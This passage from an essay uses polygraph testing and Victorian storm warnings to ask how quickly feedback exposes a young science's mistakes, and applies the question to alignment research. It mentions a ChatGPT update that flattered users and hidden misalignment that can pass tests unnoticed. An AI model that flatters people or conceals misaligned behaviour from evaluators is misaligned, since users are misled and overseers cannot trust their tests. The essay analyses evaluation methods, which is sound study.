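Confessions can make a polygraph examiner look more accurate than he is. Suppose he tosses a coin to decide whether each of 1,000 suspects is lying, and half of them are guilty. He will accuse about 250 guilty people and 250 innocent ones. If a fifth of the guilty people he accused then confess, he has about 50 confirmed successes. If no innocent person confesses and no other evidence turns up, he has no confirmed mistakes, so his record looks perfect.

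The Board of Trade and sailors on the coast found out about mistakes in FitzRoy's storm warnings within three days, and the people at risk could complain to their MPs. Polygraph mistakes are harder to discover. An honest applicant who fails usually can't prove they told the truth, and the agency never learns that it lost a good employee. A spy who passes can go undetected for years. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow, and the authorities arrested him only in 1994, nine years after he began.

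Feedback explains only part of the difference. The atmosphere obeys physical laws that scientists could discover, while there may be no bodily response that reliably distinguishes a lie from fear. The National Research Council expected further work on the polygraph to bring only modest gains in accuracy. Better feedback might not have produced a good lie detector, but agencies would have learned much sooner that the polygraph didn't work well.

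Alignment research has some of both kinds of feedback. Users noticed within days that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them, much as sailors would notice a missed gale. Testing for hidden misalignment is more like searching for spies, since the behaviour may be rare and a model that passes may show no sign of it for a long time. Researchers can instead train a model to misbehave and check whether their test catches it. Polygraph researchers did something similar with mock crimes, but the council thought their results almost certainly overstated how well the test worked in real investigations. A deliberately misaligned model may likewise be easier to catch than one that became misaligned by accident.

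### Three cases are not a rate

Eugenics, storm warnings and the polygraph can't be used to estimate how often governments are wrong to adopt a young science, because they are well-documented cases with instructive outcomes, not a random sample. If two of the three count as failures, the failure rate is 67%, but adding vaccination and radar as successes would cut it to 40%. To estimate the real rate, a historian would need a list of young sciences that governments adopted, compiled without regard to how they turned out and including those that governments quietly dropped, which are the hardest to find.
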